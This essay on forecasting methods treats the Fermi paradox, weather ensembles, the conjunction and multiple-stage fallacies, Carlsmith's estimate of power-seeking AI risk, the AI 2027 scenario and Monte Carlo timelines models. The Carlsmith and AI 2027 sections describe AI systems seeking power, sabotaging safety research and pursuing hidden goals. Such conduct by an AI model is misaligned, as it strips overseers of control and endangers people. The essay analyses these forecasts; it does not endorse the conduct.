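- the number of habitable planets around each such star
- the fraction of those planets on which life begins
- the fraction of living planets that develop intelligence
- the fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable
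- the number of years for which they remain detectable

Published estimates of *N* run from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg and his co-authors first picked a published value for each factor at random, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The mean of the results was 53 million and the median was 100, but 30% were below 1. They treat that 30% as the probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy. This suggests that an empty galaxy would be unsurprising given scientists' own estimates of the factors, even though 64% of their published estimates of *N* were above 100.

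The authors then used their own ranges for the seven factors. The mean of *N* was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. The probability that *N* was below 1 rose to 52%. The probability that it was below 10⁻¹⁰, which would leave humanity alone in the observable universe, was nearly 38%.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the origin of life. In the model, the fraction of planets where life begins depends on the rate of the necessary chemical events, the volume of suitable material and the time available. The authors thought the time was uncertain by about 3 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) and the volume by at least 20. The rate was far more uncertain, because in a simple model where molecules form by random search, it falls exponentially with their size. They combined the three factors in a lognormal distribution with a median of one origin of life per planet and a standard deviation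 of 50 orders of magnitude.

Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, this distribution gave a 41% chance that *N* was below 1. If life were certain to begin on every habitable planet, the ranges for the other factors would give only about a 10% chance that *N* was below 1, and *N* could never fall below 10⁻⁵. Anyone who thinks chemists can rule out extremely rare origins of life should therefore reject the 38% figure, but would still have no reason to go back to multiplying point estimates.

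The main calculation treats the seven factors as independent. Two causes that could link them, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts that sterilise whole regions, had only modest effects when tested. Updating the model on the fact that nobody has detected aliens raised the probability that we are alone in the galaxy to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on what the lack of detection is taken to rule out. The update cut the median for the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but cut the median lifetime of civilisations by a factor of two at most. New evidence about a product of several factors mainly changes the estimate of the factor that was least certain beforehand.

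Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, reran the model and got a 48% probability that we are alone in the galaxy, compared with 52% in the original, and a 26% probability that we are alone in the observable universe, compared with 38%. The difference may come from the unit of the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 50 in natural-log units, or about 22 orders of magnitude, reproduces both lower figures to within about a percentage point.

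Their main objection is that the original model did not account for humanity's existence. The Drake equation counts all civilisations, including ours, so they excluded every combination of factors that gave less than a 5% chance of at least one civilisation in the observable universe. This reduced the probability of being alone to 32% for the galaxy and 2.4% for the observable universe.

Baak and Snoek treat our existence as evidence about how rare life is. The usual objection is that it can't be, because only a planet with life can have observers. They answer that we should judge the evidence by how likely it was before life began, just as we would use a run of heads to judge whether a coin is fair even after seeing it. They acknowledge that this premise is disputed. Their result for the observable universe depends heavily on it, but even their 32% chance that the galaxy is otherwise empty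 is far too high for an empty galaxy to be a paradox.

A single set of plausible inputs can reveal little. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) used a separate simulation to estimate the chance that Earth would already have received a signal from within 500 light years. One set of inputs gave 23%. When they lowered the probability that advanced life dies back from 10% to 1%, their upper bound on the chance of contact reached 100%. When they also shortened the average civilisation's detectable period from 1,000 years to 100, the bound fell to 43%.

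They then drew 100,000 random combinations of inputs, from ranges they admit are arbitrary. The median bound was under 7% if one star in ten has a habitable planet and under 42% if six in ten do. With six in ten, it was under 6% if life elsewhere takes about as long to develop as it did on Earth. Most of the results lay near 0% or near 100%. The overall probability of contact is the mean across the combinations, which can be substantial even when the median is low, so the medians don't establish Spahn and Teufl's conclusion that contact was never very likely.

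### Ensemble weather forecasting

Errors in weather forecasts grow over time. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a slight difference in today's conditions can lead to very different weather later, and nobody can measure today's conditions perfectly. An error of 0.1 degrees grows to 3.2 degrees after ten days if it doubles every two days, but to only 0.4 degrees if it doubles every five.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts in 1979 without estimating their uncertainty. It produced its first ensemble forecasts, sets of many forecasts for the same period, in 1992, after more than a decade of work. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, the centre now runs its model 51 times. One run, the control, uses the best available data and an unaltered model. The other 50 start from slightly different conditions and use slightly altered versions of the model.

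The spread of the runs varies from day to day and shows how far ahead the forecast is useful. ECMWF's *Introduction to chaos, predictability and ensemble forecasts* illustrates that in some conditions, small differences at the start hardly affect the outcome. In others, the runs separate after a few days or almost at once. A forecaster who saw only the control run couldn't tell these situations apart.

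Averaging the runs can also mislead. If half of them send a storm north of a city and half send it south, the average track passes over the city, a path that none of the runs predicted. Forecasters can instead group similar runs. Buizza and Richardson's *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF* shows a forecast of pressure patterns over Europe in which the largest group contained 31 of the 51 runs.

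The share of runs in which an event occurs is only a first estimate of its probability, because all 51 runs use versions of one model and may have the same fault. Meteorologists can check the ensemble's calibration, which ECMWF calls reliability, against new weather every day.

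## Chains of steps and detailed scenarios

Some forecasts describe a sequence of events, each leading to the next. Adding detail often makes such a sequence seem more believable, but it can only make the sequence less probable.

Adding an event to a scenario can't make the scenario more likely. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), which holds whether or not the events are independent. Suppose a forecaster imagines that China steals an American company's best AI model and that the two countries then race to build superintelligence. Every future with both the theft and the race is also a future with the race, so the race is at least as likely as the combination. It is more likely if the race could also happen without the theft.

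### The conjunction fallacy

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people follow this rule. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear protests. They asked 142 Canadian undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how well a description fits, and a feminist bank teller sounds more like Linda than a bank teller does.

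They found a similar effect among 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion.

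Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual forecaster broke the rule. The two averages are inconsistent, but the rule doesn't show which one to correct. A vivid cause may have made the second group's estimate too high. The first group's estimate may also have been too low because those forecasters overlooked that an invasion could lead to the suspension.

According to Costello and Watts (2017), the conjunction fallacy helped turn psychologists away from the view that people are "intuitive statisticians" whose judgements roughly follow probability theory. Critics argue that the experiments may show only how people interpret the questions, and that the students' answers may have been sensible given how they read them. The students may have thought "Linda is a bank teller" implied that she isn't a feminist, because it appeared next to the longer option, or they may have taken "probable"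 to mean "plausible", as it can in everyday speech.

Tversky and Kahneman had tested some of these explanations. When they changed the shorter option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of students still rated the longer option as more likely. When they asked which option students would rather bet on, without using the word "probable", 56% chose the longer one. Doctors rated a pair of symptoms as more likely than one of the two 91% of the time, and 60 of the 62 doctors asked said they had not assumed that a patient described as having one symptom had no others.

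But the wording made a large difference. In another experiment, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher for 65% of them. That share fell to 25% when students instead estimated how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when they estimated the number over 55 first. Tversky and Kahneman thought counting people made it easier to see that one group contained the other. Their critics think the new wording was harder to misunderstand.

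Both explanations fit the health survey. Misunderstanding seems less likely for the Istanbul forecasters, who chose from a scale of percentages and had no second option to compare. In either case, a forecaster can take the simple precaution of asking how many of 1,000 possible futures include the race to superintelligence, and then how many of those also include the theft.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

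Another precaution is to estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks this often produces a probability that is too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his main example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

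Arbital accepts that a low initial estimate may have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was in the later stages, because a candidate who has already passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than he first appeared. The correct formula for three steps is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Here P(B | A) is the probability of B if A happens. Even forecasters who know the formula can find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds after several surprises.

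Suppose a plan has six steps, each with an 80% chance of success. If each 80% already assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the plan's chance of success is 0.8⁶, or 26%. But suppose instead that 80% is each step's chance before the plan starts, and that all six depend on whether the team is competent. There is a 75% chance that it is, in which case each step has a 95% chance. If it isn't, each step has a 35% chance. Every success is then evidence that the team is competent, so the later steps become more likely:

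| Step | Chance if all earlier steps have succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 6 | 95% |

The chance that all six succeed is now 55%. If the team also has a 20% chance of reaching the goal another way when the original plan fails, its total chance of success is 64%.

Arbital adds that people prefer moderate probabilities, so listing more steps tends to lower the final estimate. If an outcome has a 90% chance and depends on ten steps, the steps must average about 99% each. A forecaster who gives each step 95% will get only about 60%. Someone who wants a low answer can therefore get one by adding steps.

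Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps and that he knew of no other realistic route. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand how high a probability would persuade him to sign up.

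Kaufman agreed that people find it hard to update enough on imagined successes, but he still considers the method useful. Listing the steps makes people think about what could go wrong. Businesses also use it to predict how many potential customers will complete a purchase, and he thinks it works much better for them than guessing the total. The business example is less helpful for AI, because businesses can measure how many past customers went from each step to the next, and nobody has such data for the steps to superintelligence.

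There is little evidence that multiplying the estimates for each step generally gives answers that are too low. Kaufman pointed out that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples, and one of them, the cryonics estimate, has no outcome yet. Tversky and Kahneman reported that people who estimate a conjunction directly usually give a higher figure than the product of their own estimates for its parts, but this doesn't establish which figure is more accurate.

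The multiple-stage fallacy is better described as a common misuse of a valid method. The formula is a theorem, so any error must come from the probabilities or from treating a step as necessary when it isn't. Listing many routes to an outcome can cause the opposite error. If a project can fail in ten independent ways, each with a 10% chance, it has a 65% chance of failing. A forecaster who is reluctant to go below 10% for each way can therefore make almost any project look likely to fail.

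### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method to estimate the risk that AI will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joe Carlsmith was then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or persuasion
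- agentic planning: they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives
- strategic awareness: they have a reasonably accurate understanding of what they could achieve by gaining power over people

He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
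| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but are still attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

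Carlsmith described these figures as unstable and subjective, and in May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. Small changes can double the product. Raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, none by more than 12 percentage points, gives 10.4%.

He raised the main objections to the method himself: readers may not update enough on the earlier premises when they judge later ones, and dividing the argument into more premises may lower the total probability. He therefore added versions with fewer premises and versions that estimate the chance that things go well. But he warned that an argument with few premises, or none, can hide how many things have to happen.

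Catastrophe could occur even if some premises are false. For example, researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith therefore regarded the product as a lower bound for catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and suggested adding one or two percentage points. But he worried that the argument described a very specific future, and that he discussed the subject mostly with people already concerned about it.

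Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number "much too low" in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Listing what has to go right, instead of what has to go wrong, can give a higher figure. If avoiding catastrophe requires five successes, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of avoiding it is only 33%. Each list biases the estimate against the outcome it breaks into steps, because multiplying several moderate probabilities gives a low one. The best check seems to be to make both estimates and investigate any difference.

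The first premise is now much easier to accept than in 2021. Treating it as certain raises the total to 7.9% if the other probabilities stay the same, but they probably should change too. Carlsmith had counted the fifty years to 2070 as time to learn how to build safe systems. If APS systems arrive much earlier, there will be less time to learn this, and the third premise becomes more likely. Changing one probability in a chain without reconsidering the later ones can repeat the mistake Yudkowsky described.

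### Froolow's reanalysis

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Froolow argued in *Dissolving AI Risk* that forecasters should use a distribution for each of Carlsmith's steps instead of a single probability. The title refers to Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's work on the Fermi paradox. Froolow collected estimates from people interested in AI risk, combined them at random into many artificial forecasts, and multiplied the probabilities of the steps in each forecast.

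About a third of the artificial forecasts put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI below 1%, and about 8% put it above 35%. To get his headline figure of about 1.6%, Froolow converted each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), took the geometric mean of the odds and converted the result back to a probability. The ordinary average of the forecasts was about 9.7%.

One reader objected that 1.6% was the wrong figure for betting. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two machines you will use. One machine fails 0.1% of the time and the other 40% of the time. In 1,000 trials you would expect about 200 failures, so the overall probability is about 20%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 2.5%. An insurer who relied on that figure might charge $5 to cover a $100 loss and would lose an average of $15 per policy.

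The general rule is:

P(catastrophe) = the sum, over all possible situations, of P(situation) × P(catastrophe in that situation)

This is the arithmetic mean, weighted by how likely each situation is. The geometric mean is better justified for combining several equally good forecasters' estimates of the same event's probability. Froolow's data came from people's opinions, so he had some reason to use the geometric mean. But if the artificial forecasts represent different ways the world might be, a bet should be based on their arithmetic mean.

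Using distributions does not by itself lower that mean. If the probabilities for the six steps vary independently, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Multiplying the average estimates for each step would therefore have given the same answer as the simulation, apart from random error. If people who give a high probability to one step also tend to give high probabilities to the others, the correct average is higher than the product of the averages.

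The Fermi paradox differs from Carlsmith's estimate because the probability of an empty galaxy is a nonlinear function of the factors' product, while Carlsmith's product is itself a probability.

Froolow replied that the distribution mattered more than the choice of average. If there is a good chance that the risk is tiny and a small chance that it is severe, finding out which is true could be very valuable. This argument supports his approach better than the 1.6% figure does, but its strength depends on what the distribution represents. A 10% risk could consist of equal chances of 1% and 19%, or of a nine-in-ten chance of 1% and a one-in-ten chance of 91%. The split helps with a decision only if it corresponds to facts that someone could discover or that affect which actions would work.

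### What *AI 2027* claims

*AI 2027* also describes a chain of events, but it does not multiply the probabilities of the steps to get an overall probability. The scenario begins in mid-2025. AI improves at coding and starts to speed up AI research, and in early 2027 it comes close to automating coding completely. China steals the leading American company's model, which leaves China only a few months behind. By the end of 2027, AI systems have improved themselves to superintelligence.

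Meanwhile the company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they continue, and AI with goals of its own kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down for a few months, adopt a safer design and probably keep control of the AI.

Eli Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that the authors had wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. On the most important questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how involved the government would become, they tried to choose the answer they thought most likely. But the detail also required unlikely choices, such as giving the AI specific goals that Lifland recalled thinking had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

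The authors considered the ending in which the race continues more likely, but they included both endings partly because a single one might have made them seem too confident. The published forecasting models influenced the plot less than readers might assume. Lifland said the team completed much of the timelines and take-off forecasting late, when moving events by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting. The timelines model therefore served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning.

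Choosing the most likely event at every point would not have produced a realistic scenario. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the likelier option would never include it, but if the months are independent, the chance that it happens at least once is 52% over two years and 84% over five. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably contained too few strange events. A realistic scenario should resemble one random run of a Monte Carlo simulation, including some of the surprises.

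### What one path adds

A distribution might give a 28% chance that AI will match top experts by the end of 2028, but it doesn't describe the events leading up to that. In *AI 2027*, China's theft of an American company's AI model reduces the company's lead, which makes slowing down seem more dangerous when a committee votes on whether to do so. A reader who thinks the theft is unlikely can work out which later events would change. Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario, hoped it would give people something specific to disagree with, and that those who found it convincing could use it to decide what to work on.

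Writing a complete story can also show that its assumptions conflict. According to AXRP's interview, the authors tried to write a good ending in which solving the safety problem took longer than two or three months. They couldn't reconcile this with realistic international politics because the race left too little time, and they kept an ending in which humanity is lucky. This suggests that a long pause would be difficult under their assumptions, although other writers might have found a way.

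Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. But they warned against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. Scenarios favour an outcome that results from a series of likely steps over one that could happen in many different, individually unlikely ways.

A delay to AI may be likely overall even if each possible cause is unlikely. Regulation, a war in Taiwan, an electricity shortage or an unexpected technical problem could each cause one, though these may make less convincing stories than steady acceleration. If ten independent causes each have a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 40%. A forecaster who imagines only the most convincing path will probably expect AI too early.

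### Grading the scenario

Because *AI 2027* gives dates, people can compare it with events. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave an estimate of about 70–90%.

The scenario puts superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 32 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65% of that pace, superintelligence would arrive in about May 2029. At 70% it would arrive in early 2029, and at 90% in spring 2028. These dates assume that the pace stays constant and that the rest of the scenario is right.

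The pace measures only how closely events have followed one path, so a pace below 100% does not clearly mean that the authors' forecasts failed. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were already later than 2027 when they published, so both had expected events to be slower than in the story. Grading their forecasts properly would require comparing the outcome with their distributions.

The authors also graded their own work. They decided which predictions to count, how to measure them and how to combine the results, and each choice can affect the grade. For example, the scenario predicts that by early 2026, progress in AI software will be 1.5 times as fast with AI's help as with humans alone. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a study by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, which found that AI made coding 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low. The update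 also cites a survey of Anthropic's employees with an average answer of 4, which Kokotajlo thought was probably too high. Neither figure directly measures the speed of software progress, so a grader has a lot of freedom to decide whether the prediction came true.

Independent graders could reduce this problem, but they could still check only the early part of the scenario. The sections on 2025 and 2026 mostly describe better AI, more use of it and faster research. The rapid improvement to superintelligence, the AI's hidden goals and the committee's vote all come in 2027. Accurate predictions about coding would be some evidence that the authors understand the trend, but very little evidence about what goals the AI will have or how the committee will vote.

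## Building a distribution for AI timelines from uncertain parameters

*AI 2027* follows one course of events. A timelines model produces thousands of much simpler ones from different assumptions, and the share that reach a milestone by a given date is the probability of arrival by then. Forecasters build such a model in five steps:

1. Choose a causal model, a set of equations that turns inputs such as spending on chips into a date.
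2. Give each input a probability distribution.
3. Specify how the inputs depend on one another.
4. Run a Monte Carlo simulation to get thousands of dates.
5. Sort the dates and read off the percentiles. In 10,000 runs, the 1,000th date is the 10th percentile. Runs in which the milestone never arrives go at the end.

A computer does steps 4 and 5. The other steps depend on the forecaster's judgement, and extra runs can't correct a bad equation or an overconfident input.

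### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on transformative AI compared the computation needed to train such a system with the computation that developers would be able to afford. GPT-3, the most advanced model in 2020, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that Cotra found steady growth in the computing power available to AI developers and projected it forward. She also projected algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result from fewer operations. Forecasters combine computing power and algorithmic efficiency into a measure called effective compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

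Nobody knew how much effective compute would be enough. Cotra used five guesses, mostly drawn from biology. One was that an AI as smart as a human might need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. She gave each guess a weight and averaged them. This kind of average is called a mixture. Each run of a simulation picks one guess, with a probability equal to its weight, and then draws a requirement from the range around it.

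The date then follows from a division:

wait in years = powers of ten still needed ÷ powers of ten gained per year

Suppose, with invented numbers, that transformative AI needs 10³⁵ operations, about 12 powers of ten more than GPT-3 used. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 powers of ten, the wait from 2020 is 30 years. Making the requirement a thousand times larger or smaller moves the date only seven and a half years later or earlier. But if effective compute grows tenfold a year, the wait falls to 12 years. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure about the compute requirement and still get a usable date if she has the growth rate right.

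Cotra's median was around 2050, but by 2022 she had shortened it to 2040, and Astral Codex Ten puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. It also argues that her premises have held up remarkably well, because most progress since 2020 has come from growth in effective compute. As the invented example shows, a model with the right structure can still be off by decades because of one wrong input. A distribution protects against this only if the forecaster made that input's range wide enough.

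### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's calculation, effective compute grows at a rate that doesn't depend on how good AI has become. Tom Davidson's 2023 version added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. In the invented example, if AI becomes useful enough to double the growth rate after eight of the twelve powers of ten, the last four take 5 years instead of 10, and AI arrives in 2045 instead of 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

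Davidson ran his model on 10,000 random samples of its inputs. With that many runs, an outcome that has a 50% probability under the model will almost always occur in 49% to 51% of them, so sampling error hardly matters. Nearly all the remaining doubt about the forecast concerns the model's inputs and equations.

### The AI Futures Model up to the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's model uses a similar loop, with more detail about how AI helps. It calculates progress in software from projections of computing power and the human research workforce. Computing power and software determine effective compute, which determines how capable the best AI is and what share of coding tasks it can do. AI then adds to the work of human coders, which speeds up both software progress and the growth of effective compute. The model repeats these steps through simulated time until effective compute reaches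 the level required for the Automated Coder (AC).

The forecast depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, reports that the new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's earlier one. A significant reason was that the group now expected less of this early speedup.

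The effective compute required for AC is the hardest input to estimate, because no company has yet reached AC. The forecasters estimate it by extrapolating a quantity they can measure now, which they call an anchor, and guessing what value it will have when AC arrives. Until August 2026 the model had only one anchor, METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task that an AI completes at a given success rate.

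Suppose an AI can complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time, and count a working year as 2,000 hours. The wait until AC depends on the horizon that AC requires and on how fast horizons double:

| Horizon required for AC | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 working year | 60 months | 44 months |

The one-hour starting point is invented, but the other values are Kokotajlo's. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that he had cut his median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and his median requirement from three years to one. He changed the doubling time mainly because METR had measured a faster trend, and the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Together, the changes shorten the wait in the table by 25 months.

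The table assumes that every doubling takes the same time. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the AI reaches a one-year horizon in 27 months instead of 44. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that people disagree strongly about how much horizon growth will accelerate in this way, and that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does.

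They therefore added an anchor that uses the revenue of the leading AI company. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score for many benchmarks, and in August they thought the best models were gaining about 15 points a year. They then guess how much revenue the leading company will have when it reaches AC. If revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year, as they expect, AC is 14 to 17 months away if it comes at ten times today's revenue, and 28 to 34 months away if it comes at a hundred times. Because the anchor links revenue to capability instead of to the calendar, a slowdown in building data centres delays both. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

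The other new anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The authors prefer this anchor because the uplift that corresponds to AC is less uncertain than the corresponding time horizon or revenue. However, uplift is harder to measure than time horizon.

Each author gives the three anchors his own weights, with the most on uplift, and the model mixes the results by those weights. The authors were surprised that all three anchors gave similar dates for AC and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would provide, because all the anchors use the same projections of effective compute and the same people chose the inputs. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the output of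 a simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

### The uplift calculation

That simple model has three inputs, and the authors consider it the best simple way to forecast AC. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the gain, uplift minus 1, and assumes that it doubles at a constant rate. If *U* is today's uplift, *A* is the uplift at AC and *d* is the doubling time, then:

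wait = *d* × log₂((*A* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at AC. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028.

Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Assumption changed | Doublings needed | Wait | Arrival of AC |
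|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 8 months | 4.25 | 34 months | June 2029 |
| Uplift is already 4x | 2.66 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2x | 6.57 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32x | 4.95 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The last row uses the full model's median for the uplift at AC, which the authors think is a little too high. The choice between 20x and 32x matters much less than the doubling time or today's uplift. The required gain affects the forecast only through its logarithm, whereas an error in the doubling time changes the length of every doubling.

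Today's uplift is hard to establish. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x lies between the 1.04x to 1.2x from METR's study and the 4x that Anthropic employees reported on average. He also considered Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, which probably corresponds to a higher figure for coding alone. If METR's lowest figure were right and nothing else changed, AC would be 44 months away.

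The survey also helps estimate the doubling time. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25x at first and 4x seven months later, so the gain above 1x rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. But the later answers came after the company had built Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the long-term trend. Correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

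Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this would distort the doubling time only if the bias changed between the surveys. If everyone overstated the gain threefold in both surveys, the true gain rose from 0.08 to 1. Today's uplift would then be 2x instead of 4x, but the gain would still have risen twelvefold, so the doubling time would be the same. Kokotajlo nevertheless chose a longer doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose impression was that uplift was growing more slowly.

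In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more of the coding, and changes in computing power, the human workforce and research automation also affect the pace. The forecaster enters today's uplift and its current doubling time instead of setting the uplift at AC directly. The model uses these two values to calculate how capable AI has to be to reach AC.

### Sampling all the inputs together

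Each row of the table keeps most of Kokotajlo's medians fixed. To find the uncertainty in the date, a forecaster has to let every input vary at once. Suppose she takes his medians and adds the following 80% intervals, which are invented:

- today's uplift: 1.33x to 4x
- doubling time: 3.1 to 8 months
- uplift at AC: 10.5x to 39x

She treats the doubling time and the two gains as lognormal and independent. Varying only the doubling time gives an 80% interval of 13 to 34 months for the wait. Varying only today's uplift gives 13 to 29 months, and varying only the uplift at AC gives 16 to 26. When all three vary together, the interval is 10 to 38 months.

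If she had set all the inputs to their fast ends and then all to their slow ends, she would have got a range of 5 to 55 months, which is too wide for an 80% interval if the inputs are independent.

But they may not be. Someone who trusts Anthropic's survey will believe both that uplift is already high and that it is growing quickly. Someone who distrusts it may doubt both. Suppose the correlation between the logarithms of today's gain and the doubling time is −0.7, so a high uplift usually comes with a short doubling time:

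| Dependence between today's gain and the doubling time | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 21 months | 38 months |
| Correlation of −0.7 | 8 months | 21 months | 45 months |

The correlation leaves the median almost unchanged but widens the interval from 28 months to 37. For a forecast starting in August 2026, the 90th percentile moves from October 2029 to May 2030. A forecaster who reported only the median would not notice that she had left out the correlation.

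### Median inputs and the median result

In the independent case, setting every input to its median gives a wait of 21.2 months, while the median of all possible waits is 20.6 months. These two figures can be much further apart in other models.

Suppose AI has to pass two stages in turn, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years. The median for each stage is 2 years, so adding the medians gives 4 years. However, the nine equally likely combinations take 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is 7. Adding the medians leaves out the chance of a six-year stage. Each stage takes six years only a third of the time, but at least one of them does in five of the nine combinations.

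When waits with long right tails follow one another, adding their medians often gives an earlier date than the median of the simulated dates. If AI can reach the milestone by any of several routes, the earliest of the routes' median dates is instead later than the simulated median. Correlations between inputs can also make the two results differ, as can discarding runs that contradict known facts, such as those in which an automated coder (AC) already exists.

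In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project extrapolated AI's research taste to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. They got July or September 2027, depending on whether they accounted for uncertainty in the inputs. This two-month difference is small compared with most forecasters' uncertainty about SAR, but it is a large share of a predicted wait of less than a year.

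Sampling does not explain every such gap. Kokotajlo's published median for AC in August was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple uplift model gave with his median inputs. The published figure came from the full model, which has different equations and uses all three anchors, and he had moved it one month earlier himself.

### The forecasts of August 2026

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives three percentiles for each author's final forecast of AC. These start from the model's output and include the author's own adjustments:

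| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The authors' early dates differ by five months, their medians by just over two years and their late dates by 40 years. Colleagues who use the same model can nearly agree about how soon AC might come but disagree widely about how late. All three distributions have a long right tail. Lifland's early date, for example, is less than three years before his median, but his late date is about 41 years after it.

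All three forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so these tails don't come from the possibility that governments will restrict AI. Even under that assumption, Lifland thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AC would arrive after October 2070. He and Halstead both moved their forecasts for AC later to allow for unidentified mistakes in the model. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was too high, so he lowered it to 60%.

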